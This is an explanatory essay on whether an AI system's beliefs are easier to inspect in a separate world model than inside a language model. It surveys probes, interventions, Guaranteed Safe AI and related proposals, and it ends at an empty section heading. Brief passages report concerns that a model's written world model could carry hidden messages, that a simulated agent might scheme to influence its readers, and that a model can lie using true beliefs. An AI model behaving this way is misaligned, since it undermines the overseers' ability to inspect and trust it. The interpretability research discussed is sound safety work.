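# Are an AI system's beliefs easier to inspect in a separate world model than inside a language model?

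## What a world model is and where an AI system can keep one

A world model is a part or property of an AI system that represents the state of the system's environment, such as which rooms a house has, where the furniture is, and whether the back door is locked. In a stronger sense of the term, a world model also predicts how that state will change, for example what will happen if a robot turns the door handle. Engineers can write a world model by hand, or a system can learn one in training.

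World models matter to AI safety because a system acts on what it represents as true. Here, a belief is a representation that a system treats as true when it predicts, answers or acts; the word does not imply consciousness. Some researchers argue that an AI system should keep its picture of the world in a separate, human-readable component, so that people can examine its beliefs before relying on the system. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no such component, so researchers have to infer what these models represent from their internal activity. Whether a separate component would make beliefs easier to inspect depends on the form of its contents and on whether the rest of the system uses them.

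### Maps and simulators

Researchers disagree about how much a model must do to count as a world model. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, borrows a scale from the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas that ranks models by the questions they can answer. A look-up table, which holds memorised answers to a fixed set of questions, is at the bottom. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury and Earth will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show their positions tomorrow. Working out how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier requires a simulator that computes gravity.

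In the weak sense, a world model is a map of the current state of the system's environment. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use this sense in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* and leave the effects of actions to later work. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose control network represents the robot's place in a simplified floor plan of the living room. They don't count a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe position from a table of move sequences as having a world model, even though it never errs. Their formal definition, which has several further conditions, concerns what happens inside a system, not how well it performs.

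The strong sense corresponds to the simulator and comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a system that takes the current state and an action and gives probabilities for the next state, the next observation and the reward. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (World Labs, 2026) distinguishes the state, which is everything that is the case in the environment, from an observation, which is the partial view that reaches the agent, such as the pixels of a camera image. For example, a camera can't show the bolt of a lock inside a door frame, so a robot has to infer the bolt's position from what has happened so far, such as a handle that would not turn.

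Specialists differ on what counts as a world model. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) requires it to capture how a robot and its surroundings change under the robot's actions, so generating plausible video of the future is not enough. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) counts a policy, which maps observations and goals to actions, only if it explicitly models future states or outcomes. A model can also represent the world well without predicting it well, or the reverse. For example, a robot could correctly represent a door as locked but be wrong about what its key will do. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that one model may infer a compact state that is useful for decisions but still render poor images, while another may generate believable futures without having identified the state or the causes at work.

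### From Craik's small-scale models to learned ones

The idea of a world model is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and tries out actions on the model before taking them. Craik used "model" to mean a physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates. Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys on levers, does not look like a tide, but it combines oscillations so that its output follows the water level. Craik added that every working model is an analogy and will at some point behave differently from the process it imitates.

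Early AI researchers wrote such models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, answered questions about blocks on a simulated tabletop, but handcrafted models failed in more realistic settings, according to Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave up on them, saying that "the world is its own best model". *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) described mobile robots that operated unsupervised in ordinary offices and had no division between central and peripheral systems. Critics often took this as an argument against all representation, but Brooks rejected that reading in a later paper, quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*.

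World models returned as something a system learns. Jürgen Schmidhuber had already described a controller with an added module, the "world model", that learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. He and David Ha revived the design in 2018 with modern neural networks. Zidan and colleagues trace the development of learned world models from there to the Dreamer systems, which learn behaviour inside a learned model, and to DeepMind's MuZero, which plans with a model that predicts only the quantities planning requires. Companies now sell learned world models as products. World Labs released Atlas, which lets users generate and reconstruct worlds, on November 12, 2026, according to the company's *Research & Insights*.

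### Weights and activations

Learned world models and language models are both neural networks. A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers through many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple fixed function. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights normally stay fixed.

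Activations are the numbers that a network's layers compute while turning a particular input into an output, and they change with every input. They hold what the network has computed about the current input, while its weights hold what it retains from training. A latent representation is a set of internal numbers that stand for something the system does not observe directly, such as the position of the hidden bolt.

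A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. In *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023), Kenneth Li describes the training as a guessing game in which the network receives part of a sentence and guesses the next word, and the algorithm updates the weights according to the result. Developers usually train the network further to follow instructions and to reason, but they never set aside a part of it for facts about the world. If the network comes to represent such facts, it does so because they help with the training task.

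An agent that plans with a learned simulator keeps its world model in a separate network, which learns to predict the next state from the current state and an action. Before acting, the agent uses this network to predict the consequences of several candidate actions some steps ahead, then takes the action with the best predicted outcome. A language model can also write a plan, but it has no separate simulator unless engineers add one. Engineers decide where the planning agent's world model is and what it learns to predict, so nobody has to search for it.

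### One locked door in three places

Suppose a household robot has tried the back door and found it locked. It could keep that knowledge as readable data, in a database, a file or a program with a line that gives the door's status. Shakey, a mobile robot that the research institute SRI worked on from 1966 to 1972, had this type of world model. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the model's specification, a collection of logical statements about rooms, doors, wall faces, objects and the robot itself. One statement gives the "doorstatus" of door d1 as "open". An experimenter at a teletype could enter FETCH to list all simple statements that matched a pattern, DELETE to remove them, or REPLACE to record that a closed door was now open. Shakey's planning program used the same statements directly as premises and combined them with descriptions of what each action would do, so the robot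 also had a model in the strong sense. This was easier than it would be in a home, because the researchers had furnished Shakey's rooms with boxes and wedges painted a uniform red, grey or white.

The robot could instead keep its knowledge in a separate trained network. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built a three-part agent for a car-racing game. A vision network compressed each video frame into a latent vector of 32 numbers. A memory network took the current vector, the agent's action and its own running summary of the past, and predicted the probabilities of the next vector. A controller then chose steering, acceleration and braking from the outputs of the other two. The vision network had about 4.3 million adjustable numbers, the memory network about 422,000 and the controller 867, so almost everything the agent had learned about the track lay outside the controller. With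 both networks, the agent averaged 906 over 100 random tracks, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. Without the memory network, it averaged 632 and wobbled through the corners.

This racing agent did not try out alternatives before each turn, because the memory network's activations already carried information about what was likely to come. In a second game, where the agent had to dodge fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the memory network's predictions, which they call a dream, then moved it to the real game.

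In a household robot of the same design, the vision network could not determine whether the back door is locked, because a closed door looks the same locked or unlocked. The memory network could, if its running summary recorded that the robot had tried the handle and the door had not opened. The belief would then be a pattern in that network's activations. A separate store may therefore not be readable, since an engineer would know which component to inspect but would find no entry with the word "locked" in it.

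If a language model controls the robot, there is no separate store. The model might receive a running log ("You turn the handle of the back door. It does not move.") and write the next instruction. Its general knowledge about doors and keys is spread through its weights, along with grammar and everything else it has learned. Its belief that this particular door is locked is held in the activations it computes as it processes the log, and can exist even if the word "locked" never appears in the text. The model may also write "the door is locked" into the log, where anyone can read it, but that sentence might not match the belief in the activations.

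### Probes, interventions and inspection

Researchers use probes to find out what activations represent. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of the world from a network's activations. To test whether a language model represents the door as locked, a researcher would run the model on many stories, some with a locked door and some with an unlocked one, record the activations at the word "door", and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier also succeeds on new stories, the activations carry information about whether the door is locked.

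Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) did almost exactly this in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, using the language models BART and T5 on transcripts of generated text adventures. To test the statement that a wooden door is locked, their probe averaged the activations at the words "wooden door" and classified the statement as true, false or unknown. On T5 it got every fact right for 96.9% of the objects and pairs of objects, but always guessing the most frequent state of each object already achieves 81.8%. When every fact about a whole scene had to be right, the probe succeeded in 53.8% of cases, while guessing this way succeeded in under 2%. A probe on a network with random weights reached 11.3%, so most of the success came from what the language model had learned.

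A probe can still pick up clues that have little to do with how the model represents the situation, such as a door that happens to be closed in most of the stories. *SelfIE* (2024), which introduces a method for having a language model describe its own internal representations, includes a test on open and closed wooden doors. The test's data rule out this shortcut, because a linear probe does no better than chance when given only the door's name or only the story.

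An accurate probe shows that information is present in the network, but testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal representation that should alter behaviour in a predictable way. Li, Nye and Andreas tried this with stories about beakers of coloured liquid. Two stories began with the same list of full beakers, but the first beaker was then emptied in story A and the second in story B. The researchers took the activations from story A and replaced those for the second beaker with the corresponding ones from story B. Neither story described both beakers as empty, but the combined activations should represent that state. T5 then produced instructions compatible with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unaltered stories. The effect is large, but a quarter of the instructions still did not fit, and the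 experiment does not show whether the model's ordinary mistakes come from errors in the state it represents. A similar test for the robot would insert activations from a story in which someone has just unlocked the door, then check whether the next instruction changes from fetching the key to opening the door.

A system's beliefs are inspectable when a person with access to it can find what it represents about a question, check that reading, and know what the reading leaves out. With Shakey, a person could find the status of a door by typing one command. In a neural network, a probe can find what is represented, and an intervention can partly check the reading. In both cases, it is harder to establish what the reading leaves out. A probe for locked doors doesn't show whether the robot also represents someone asleep in the next room. Shakey's FETCH command listed only what the programmers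 had chosen to express as statements, so it left out the robot's skill at pushing boxes, which was in its action routines.

An audit is a systematic inspection against a stated requirement, usually done so that other people can rely on the result. After a burglary, an insurer might want to establish whether the robot represented the back door as locked when it shut down for the night. The insurer would need a record of the robot's internal state at that moment, a way to read it, and a reading sound enough that the robot's manufacturer would accept it too.

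## The argument for a separate, readable world model

Few advocates of separate world models set out their case step by step, and most have some aim other than inspection, such as fewer errors or a proof of safety. Taken together, their reasons amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Location: the system's beliefs about the world sit in one identifiable component.
2. Readability: the contents of that component are in a form people can read.
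3. Dependence: the system's predictions and actions depend on that component, and on no equivalent store elsewhere.
4. Comparison: a language model's implicit representations do worse on location, readability or dependence.

If all four hold, the separate design is easier to inspect. Its beliefs may still be false, but an inspector could see them.

### Robots that fail one premise

Suppose a household robot runs on several hundred small programs, each of which keeps its own notes in plain English, and the robot acts on these notes alone. The security program has noted that the back door is locked, but the cleaning program, which took the rubbish out at nine, has noted that it is open. This robot fails only on location, because its beliefs about the door are stored in more than one place. Anyone can read both notes, but an inspector who stops after finding one will be wrong about part of what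 the robot does next.

A robot whose planner gets all its information from a single trained network meets every requirement except readability. Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent comes close to this case.

A robot fails on dependence if it has a readable database but doesn't use it to decide what to do. Suppose its engineers can see the entry "back door: locked" on a screen, but the network that moves the arms uses the camera and a separate memory. The entry may be correct, but changing it would not change what the robot does.

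The comparison premise concerns how easily the rival design, a language model, can be inspected. If researchers had a complete and tested dictionary for a language model, they could find the activations relevant to any question, translate them into a sentence, and show that the model acts on what the sentence describes. A separate database would then have no advantage, though it would be as easy to inspect as before. The comparison is also clear only if the separate component fully meets the other three premises. A database that covers most of what a robot acts on might be easier to read than a language model and still leave out the one belief that mattered.

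### Separating knowledge from inference

In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the PhD student Edward Hu argue for separating a system's knowledge from the machinery that uses it to reason. A world model holds the knowledge, and an inference machine finds answers that fit it. The world model should be compact, because the smallest set of facts that explains the data is the most likely to hold in new situations. The inference machine has to be large, because questions can be hard to answer even when the knowledge is simple. In the board game Go, the world model needs only a few rules, but playing at champion level takes a very large network.

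A language model uses one network both to represent the world and to make inferences, which Bengio and Hu call its Achilles' heel. A network large enough to infer well can also learn an overcomplicated picture of the world, which then fails on unfamiliar cases. They propose training two components instead, a world model and an inference machine. The training procedure would train the inference machine on questions put to the world model, scoring each answer by how well it fits the relevant knowledge. A computer can generate such questions without limit, so the inference machine could be very large without merely memorising its examples.

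Their main concern is reliability, and their world model does not have to be readable. It could be a neural network that takes a question and a proposed answer and returns a number for how well they fit. An inspector could enter the question "Is the back door locked?" with the answer "yes" and get a score. That is more convenient than a list of activations, but the inspector could not tell what the score was based on.

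The design also leaves it uncertain how much the robot's actions would depend on the world model. The inference machine learns to quickly give answers that would otherwise take a slow search, and in doing so it would absorb much of the world model's content into its own weights. If the two later disagreed about the door, the robot would act on the inference machine's answer, and an inspector who had read only the world model would be wrong about which answer the robot was using.

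### A format that many modules share

Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher, makes readability the central goal. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (Ruthenis, 2023) starts from hypothetical tools that would let people see everything an advanced AI knows and add or remove concepts, while its plans and values stayed opaque. Ruthenis argues that these tools would be enough to make the AI safe, because people could define its goal in terms of the things they care about, or even discard the rest of the system and train a new decision-maker on top of the world model.

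Ruthenis has two reasons for thinking that people could read such a model. One is that its concepts must share a stable format. The planner and the many learned habits that steer behaviour in particular situations all need access to every concept, and they could not use the concepts if the format varied between them or changed over time. An analyst who worked out how a robot encodes the state of one door could therefore read the state of every door, and in the best case could decode the whole model at once.

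A consistent format can still be unreadable, as when a spreadsheet file is opened in a text editor and looks like gibberish. To argue that people could understand the world model's contents, Ruthenis relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that efficient ways of summarising the world are largely a feature of the world itself. If so, different learners should arrive at the same concepts, and an AI's concepts should make sense to people.

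One commenter on the post replied that the hypothesis covers only concepts that have a natural abstraction, that the AI has learned faithfully, and that people can understand. Trees and dogs plausibly meet these conditions. Another commenter pointed out that a world model can divide the same reality in several ways, and that training affects which of them it leaves out. Ruthenis's own example is humanity, which a system could sort by ethnicity, profession or political movement, each giving a different hierarchy of concepts. An inspector might find a concept that roughly matches "intruder" and miss another that the planner uses more.

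Ruthenis is also more confident about reading the map, which stores concepts, than about reading the simulator. For example, the robot's entry for the door might be easy to read, while its forecast of what a burglar would do to the door might rely on rules of thumb that have no common format.

The argument from shared use requires a single world model. Ruthenis gives the example of an AI that plays chess against people and also argues with them. If the two tasks never overlap, it can keep a separate model for each. If it argues with its opponent during the game, a heated exchange may affect the opponent's next move, so the AI does better by pooling what it knows. Ruthenis acknowledges that experiments on editing facts in language models suggest current models do not pool their knowledge this way. Ruthenis's explanation is that either researchers have not yet found the unified model or one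 forms only in more capable systems. The second possibility makes the claim hard to test on any existing model.

This post is also harder to cite in favour of a separate design because Ruthenis predicts that training will produce a unified, consistently formatted world model in any sufficiently capable AI. If so, a capable language model would have one too, and the comparison premise would lose much of its support.

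Ruthenis later took a different approach in *Research Agenda* (2025). It grants that neural networks may contain neat structures, but says that people lack the "key" for deciphering them. It proposes an automated process for compressing a large and varied body of data into a program, with the program's length measured in a language people already understand, such as Python. An opaque neural network would be a very long Python program, because every parameter would have to be listed separately. The shortest program should instead build complicated concepts out of simpler ones in small steps, so that a reader could trace any term back to plain Python.

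This version would make the world model readable by construction if the world can be described in such steps. Ruthenis argues that it can, because people understand biology through organs, tissues and cells despite their small working memories. The process does not exist yet. Ruthenis divides the work into three subproblems and describes one of them, finding suitable datasets automatically, as "basically greenfield".

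### Proofs and certificates

Guaranteed Safe AI is a research programme that uses a world model to prove that an AI system meets a safety specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For the household robot, the specification might require that the back door stay locked overnight unless there is a fire, and the world model would describe how locks, fires and the robot's arm behave.

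A world model of this kind contains the assumptions behind the proof, but the robot may hold different beliefs in its own network. If engineers let the robot act only when the verifier approves, the readable model can block any action. But the robot's reasons for proposing to unlock the door at three in the morning would still be in the network. An audit of the world model would show why the verifier allowed the action, which would help in investigating a burglary, but it wouldn't show what the robot believed.

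The programme does not always require a readable model. In the LessWrong discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defender of the approach described two ways to build a world model. People and language models could write it together, which might make it readable by default. Alternatively, engineers could train an opaque network to directly predict the quantities in the specification. The defender accepted that people might trust the opaque version less.

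Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, rules out an opaque world model. Regulators certify a machine after a limited number of tests, and those tests are evidence about untested cases only if engineers have a manageable theory of how the machine works. Worden gives the example of a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, an engineer knows that 120 entries are right but nothing about the rest. Engineers can trust a pocket calculator more because they can use the theory of multiplication to prove that its method works for any pair of numbers.

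Worden argues that a neural network is like the table, because the only complete theory of it is a list of billions of weights. He concludes that a world model meant to make an AI certifiable must be conventional software. The same applies to a second component, which tracks what the user and the AI both take for granted in a conversation and stops unsafe output from the language model. In this design, the language model is like a car's engine, and the readable components are like the steering and brakes. Worden criticises Bengio's more recent plans because they use neural networks as the world model, even in the short term.

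The argument strongly supports readability but overstates the case against neural networks. A theory of a network need not mention every weight. The beaker experiment by Li, Nye and Andreas relied only on a simple hypothesis about where T5 represents each beaker, and most of the instructions fitted it. This evidence falls far short of what a regulator would accept for a lift or an aircraft, but it explains more about the network than a list of weights would.

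The psychologist Gary Marcus also wants AI systems to have explicit world models, to make them more reliable. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he writes that language models "try to make do without anything like traditional explicit world models". His claim supports the comparison premise on location and readability, but it does not settle how well researchers can recover the implicit representations that language models do have.

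### Control without readability

Yann LeCun wants AI systems to have a world model so that they can plan. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses a design in which a person specifies a target state and the system searches for a sequence of actions that its world model predicts will lead there. One could see this as a way to make AI controllable, because whoever sets the target decides what every plan aims at.

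None of this makes the world model readable. LeCun wants the search to take place in an "abstract continuous representation space" rather than in language. The network learns this space by discarding details it can't predict, and an engineer would still need probes to find out what the space represents.

Control is also less secure than it looks if people have no way to read the world model. Suppose a robot's target is a locked back door, but its learned representation does not distinguish a locked door from one that is merely closed. The robot would shut the door, the predicted state would match the target, and the search would end. The door would be left unlocked even though the objective was fixed and the planner pursued it correctly.

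### Too weak or too expensive

A readable world model is of little use if it can't predict the world about as well as the system it is meant to check. In the discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic thought that writing a readable model that predicts as well as a capable AI was probably "totally unworkable even with vast amounts of AI labor". For an AI that writes software, the world model would have to distinguish safe code from code with a security flaw that nobody has yet discovered. If it could not, a cautious verifier would have to reject all the AI's code. Making this distinction would take nearly as much intelligence as the AI has.

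The defender replied that the model has to predict only the quantities in the safety specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the Earth's climate, and cryptographers can prove that a protocol is secure, under stated assumptions, without predicting what its users will do. The critic answered that engineers already have tools for such cases, and that in harder ones almost anything might affect the quantity being predicted. The defender's best example of a case between the two was a detailed computer model of the human body. It could show whether a new drug is harmful to swallow, even if the AI that designed the drug knew many things the model left out. Nobody has built such a model, so the example mainly shows what the programme needs.

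Inspecting a robot's beliefs requires a less complete world model than a proof does. An insurer can find out what the robot believed about the back door without a model of burglars. But if the readable model is weak, the robot may not depend on it alone. If the robot performs better when its control network also gets the raw camera image, engineers have a commercial reason to connect the camera, and the robot will then act on some information that never enters the database.

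Limited computing power could have a similar effect. In the discussion of *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, one participant considered having a language model write a world model in text and consult it when planning. The participant expected the text to drift towards "alien wordings" or to carry hidden messages. They thought that forcing it to stay readable would make it enormous, and that running a whole language model for every step of every query would take far more computing power than the world would soon have. The participant gave no calculation for this estimate, but the worry that making a world model more readable makes it less efficient doesn't depend on the exact figure.

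The Scientist AI is a later design built around a predictor of whether statements are true. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio maintains that the design can be safe without being more expensive than current systems, and that it might be more capable. Critics answer that leading AI systems are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that the design may arrive too late to matter.

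The same concern applies more strongly to Ruthenis's compression programme, for which *Research Agenda* gives an optimistic estimate of three to five years. A commenter who works on program induction, the automatic discovery of programs from data, said the programme would require a major revolution in that field or even a complete solution to its central problem. Ruthenis answered that new tools can make an old problem easy, as the car did for travelling faster than a horse. The commenter agreed but saw no algorithm that would make this problem easy. Such an algorithm would also help people build more powerful agents, and Ruthenis agrees that researchers should not publish the details openly. Secrecy would complicate an audit, since outsiders would have to trust a readable model without knowing how its makers produced it.

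### Readable line by line

A world model written as text or code may still be impossible for anyone to understand. In Worden's example of a multiplication table, anyone can read a single entry, but reading entries one at a time never shows whether the whole table is correct. A world model with billions of statements could have the same problem even if every statement were in plain English. Ruthenis expects that reading the final output of the compression process would be like making sense of "a vast complex codebase" while also learning new physics from a textbook.

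Supporters can reply that inspectors rarely need to understand the whole model. Shakey's experimenters could look up one door without reading the rest, and a search works as well on a billion entries as on a hundred, as long as the names keep their meaning. Ruthenis also wants the model to be hierarchical, so that a reader can work down from a general concept to a particular case. These features help with questions the inspector already has in mind, but much less with knowing what the model leaves out or noticing that twenty harmless entries together imply something dangerous.

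### World models and agents

The strategy assumes that engineers can separate a model of the world from an agent that acts in it. The critic in the Guaranteed Safe AI discussion doubted that the distinction would be "very real in practice", because reasoning well about the world is a kind of activity with goals. A commenter on *Research Agenda* made the same point using the example of wrinkled shirts. One could investigate endless questions about them, such as whether a sheep's diet affects how its wool creases, and only something that wants or cares about particular outcomes has a reason to study one question before another. If the component that chooses what to investigate also shapes what the system represents, reading the world model alone gives an incomplete account of the system's beliefs.

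Ruthenis replied that people could make these choices themselves, by selecting the data and putting together the concepts they need. That may work for a scientific tool that answers one question at a time, but a robot that has to react to a noise at the back door cannot wait for a person to make those choices.

An accurate world model also has to represent agents. Another commenter on *Research Agenda* warned that a detailed enough simulation of an intelligent agent might start to act strategically, for instance by trying to influence the people who read the results. Ruthenis's simplest remedy is to leave agents out of the data and model only biology or physics. The commenter doubted that this was possible, since people have influenced nearly everything that anyone records. Such models also wouldn't meet Worden's standard for a certifiable system, whose world model must cover people's minds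 and social lives because much of the harm from AI occurs there. A household robot, for example, needs to represent at least the residents of the house and the possibility of a burglar.

The defender of Guaranteed Safe AI thought a world model was unlikely to scheme unless its makers trained it on tasks that require an agent, or trained it to imitate something that might scheme, such as a human. But the defender conceded that a guarantee would need some additional property, such as interpretability. Engineers who rely on the world model being a passive description would then have to read it before they could be sure it was one.

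## Explicit, implicit and separately stored beliefs

Whether knowledge has its own location, the first premise, is a separate question from whether people can read it. People easily confuse the two, but all four combinations of answers occur.

A system stores a belief separately if it keeps the belief in an identifiable component that the other components consult. A belief is explicit if someone can read off its content with little further computation, and implicit if recovering the content takes more computation or analysis.

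Explicitness comes in degrees. Suppose a household robot's database doesn't record whether a door is locked, only how many times the bolt has moved since an installer left it open. If the number is 37, anyone who knows the convention can quickly work out that the door is locked, because 37 is odd. If the database held only a five-year log of the bolt's movements, the same information would be there, but someone would have to count the movements first. Explicitness also depends on who or what is using the information. A planner may be able to use a list of 32 numbers immediately, while a person needs a probe to interpret it.

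| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Stored separately | A database, such as Shakey's statements about doors | A learned latent simulator, such as the memory network in Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent |
| Not stored separately | A written chain of reasoning | A language model's weights |

A chain of reasoning is the text that a language model writes on its way to an answer. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) calls this text "pre-interpreted" because it already consists of sentences. But the same network writes the text and reads it back, and Chalmers expects the text to leave out important parts of what the network represents. An inspector can read the explicit statements in the text but has no separate component in which to find the rest of what the network represents.

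The weights hold only some of a language model's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* points out that only a few of an adult's beliefs can be at the front of the mind at once. People still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep. Chalmers places such inactive beliefs in a network's weights and its active judgements in the activations. An insurer with a recording of every activation on the night of a burglary would therefore lack the beliefs that the robot had but did not call on. If the robot had learned that the lock sticks in cold weather but failed to recall it, that missing belief might be the reason for the claim.

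### Rules built into the machinery

Even a system with a database can treat something as true without having an entry for it. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1982 distinction between explicit, implicit and tacit representation. An explicit representation is physically present in the system, which can interpret and use it. Dennett uses "implicit" narrowly, for whatever follows logically from the explicit representations. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. A tacit representation is part of how the system works. Implicit and tacit representations are both implicit in the broader sense that an inspector has to work them out.

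Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator, which displays "4" for "2 + 2" without looking up the sum or a rule of arithmetic. Its engineers used the rules to design circuits that behave accordingly. If the calculator worked from a table of sums, the entries would be explicit representations.

Worden's comparison complicates the case for readability, because the calculator is more trustworthy than the huge multiplication table but has less explicit content. The theory that justifies trusting the calculator is in the engineers' heads and design documents, so searching the calculator's memory would not reveal it.

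Tacit representations can also look like opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* reports Dennett's example of a chess computer that, one might reasonably say, thinks it is good to get its queen out early, although its program contains no representation with that content. Similarly, if a household robot's planner prefers short routes and the back door is farthest from the charging dock, the robot will check that door last every night. The residents might say it thinks the back door matters least. The insurer could search the database for an entry about the importance of doors and find nothing, although the robot's tendency helps explain why the door was still open at midnight.

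Some researchers would not call this representation. A female cricket finds a mate by following his song. Her tracheal tube is built to transmit the song of her own species, and each burst triggers a turn towards it and a few steps. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that she does this without anything worth calling an internal representation. Spitzer replies that her body carries information about how to find a mate and has the function of carrying that information, and that this is enough for a tacit representation.

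Engineers cannot move such knowledge into a store just by writing it down. They could add the sentence "check the back door last" to the robot's database, but the sentence would only describe the habit, which would still come from the planner's preference for short routes. For the entry to affect the robot's behavior, they would have to rebuild the planner to use it.

### Zebras without overcoats

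Most people believe that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, though hardly anyone has thought about it. Dennett used this example in 1977 to argue that a person can believe something without having a mental representation of it. There are countless similar beliefs. A household robot may act as if a burglar could not climb through a letterbox, even if it has never represented how their sizes compare.

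Someone inspecting the robot's database would find premises that imply such beliefs, like the width of the letterbox and the usual size of an adult. The inspector could not expect to find every conclusion, because there may be infinitely many. Chalmers points out that a system that believes one statement arguably also believes every "or" statement that contains it. If the robot believes that the back door is locked, it would also believe that the back door is locked or the Moon is made of cheese, and any other statement could follow the "or".

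Chalmers raises this problem for what he calls thought logging, a proposed method for recording a system's beliefs, goals and similar states over time. He suggests restricting the log to active judgements, to the most significant states on some scale, or to states that match a search. Each restriction leaves something out. A log of active judgements would omit the letterbox, and a search would find it only if the inspector thought to look for it.

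An inspector who reads the system's premises can also credit it with conclusions it hasn't drawn. Suppose the database says that the side window is open and that the back door's inner bolt is within arm's reach of that window. A person who reads both entries sees that a burglar could reach in and draw the bolt, but the robot may never have combined them. People make the same kind of omission. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, note that someone can have a long-standing belief that the car keys are in the refrigerator and still go on searching the bedroom.

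To find out whether the robot knew of the danger, the insurer would need the robot's inference procedure as well as its database. The insurer could then run the procedure on a copy of that night's entries, with the same computing time the robot had, and see whether it reached the conclusion. Shakey's premises and descriptions of actions were written out, so a person could follow the planner's steps. In Bengio and Hu's proposal, the inference machine is a very large neural network. The insurer could observe which answers it gave, but would have the usual difficulty explaining why a neural network gave them.

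### What makes a representation a belief

While planning, the robot may represent the back door as unlocked because it believes the door is unlocked, wants it to be unlocked, or is working out what would happen if it were. Chalmers argues that an interpreter has to identify both the statement and the system's attitude to it. Finding that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a network does not show whether the network represents killing humans or not killing them, or whether that representation is a goal or a description.

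Separate storage has an advantage here, even if an inspector can't read the contents. Engineers can give a robot one component for how things are and another for what it should achieve, a division that a language model lacks. The inspector can then tell whether a representation is a belief or a goal by which component it is in, provided that the robot uses the components as designed.

Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four standards for treating an internal representation in a language model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

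Accuracy requires the representation to be right on a reasonable share of the questions the model should be able to answer. This is because a model's beliefs should help explain why it does its tasks well, which they could not do if they were mostly false. But accuracy alone is a poor guide. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to distinguish true from false statements well. Their data included sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is roughly chance. The probes had picked up some property that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

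A coherent representation classifies "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way, and reverses the classification when someone adds "not". It is also consistent on combined claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, though nobody knows which. But coherence doesn't single out belief either, because a representation of what most people in the West think could pass the same tests.

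Uniformity requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Inspectors need this most when they do not know the right answer, since they have to rely on a method they tested elsewhere. The evidence for uniformity in language models is mixed at best. Marks and Tegmark found cases in which the direction in activation space that marks truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this weak evidence against uniformity and expect that better reading methods could recover it.

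The standard of use requires the representation to help determine what the model does, as a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model advising someone who is going out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model then recommends a newspaper, they have evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing. A model can use the same true belief to lie or to give honest advice. The effect of a grammatical representation is easier to predict. If researchers change "people" from plural to singular inside the model, it should predict "is" instead of "are".

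The standards are useful for judging databases too. A well-designed database is uniform, since the same command can retrieve the status of a door, a window or a key. An inspector can check much of its coherence by searching for entries that contradict each other. But the format doesn't guarantee that the entries are accurate or that the robot uses them. The entry "back door: locked" might be a week old. The planner might also ignore it, in which case the entry is stored in the robot but isn't one of its beliefs.

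Chalmers sets a lower threshold than Herrmann and Levinstein. He is willing to say even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. For language models, he treats a stable wrong answer as a sign of a false belief. If the answer changes with the wording of the question, he takes this to suggest that the model makes different judgements at different times. An inspector who asks what a model believes about the back door may therefore find that it has no settled view.

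### One belief at a time

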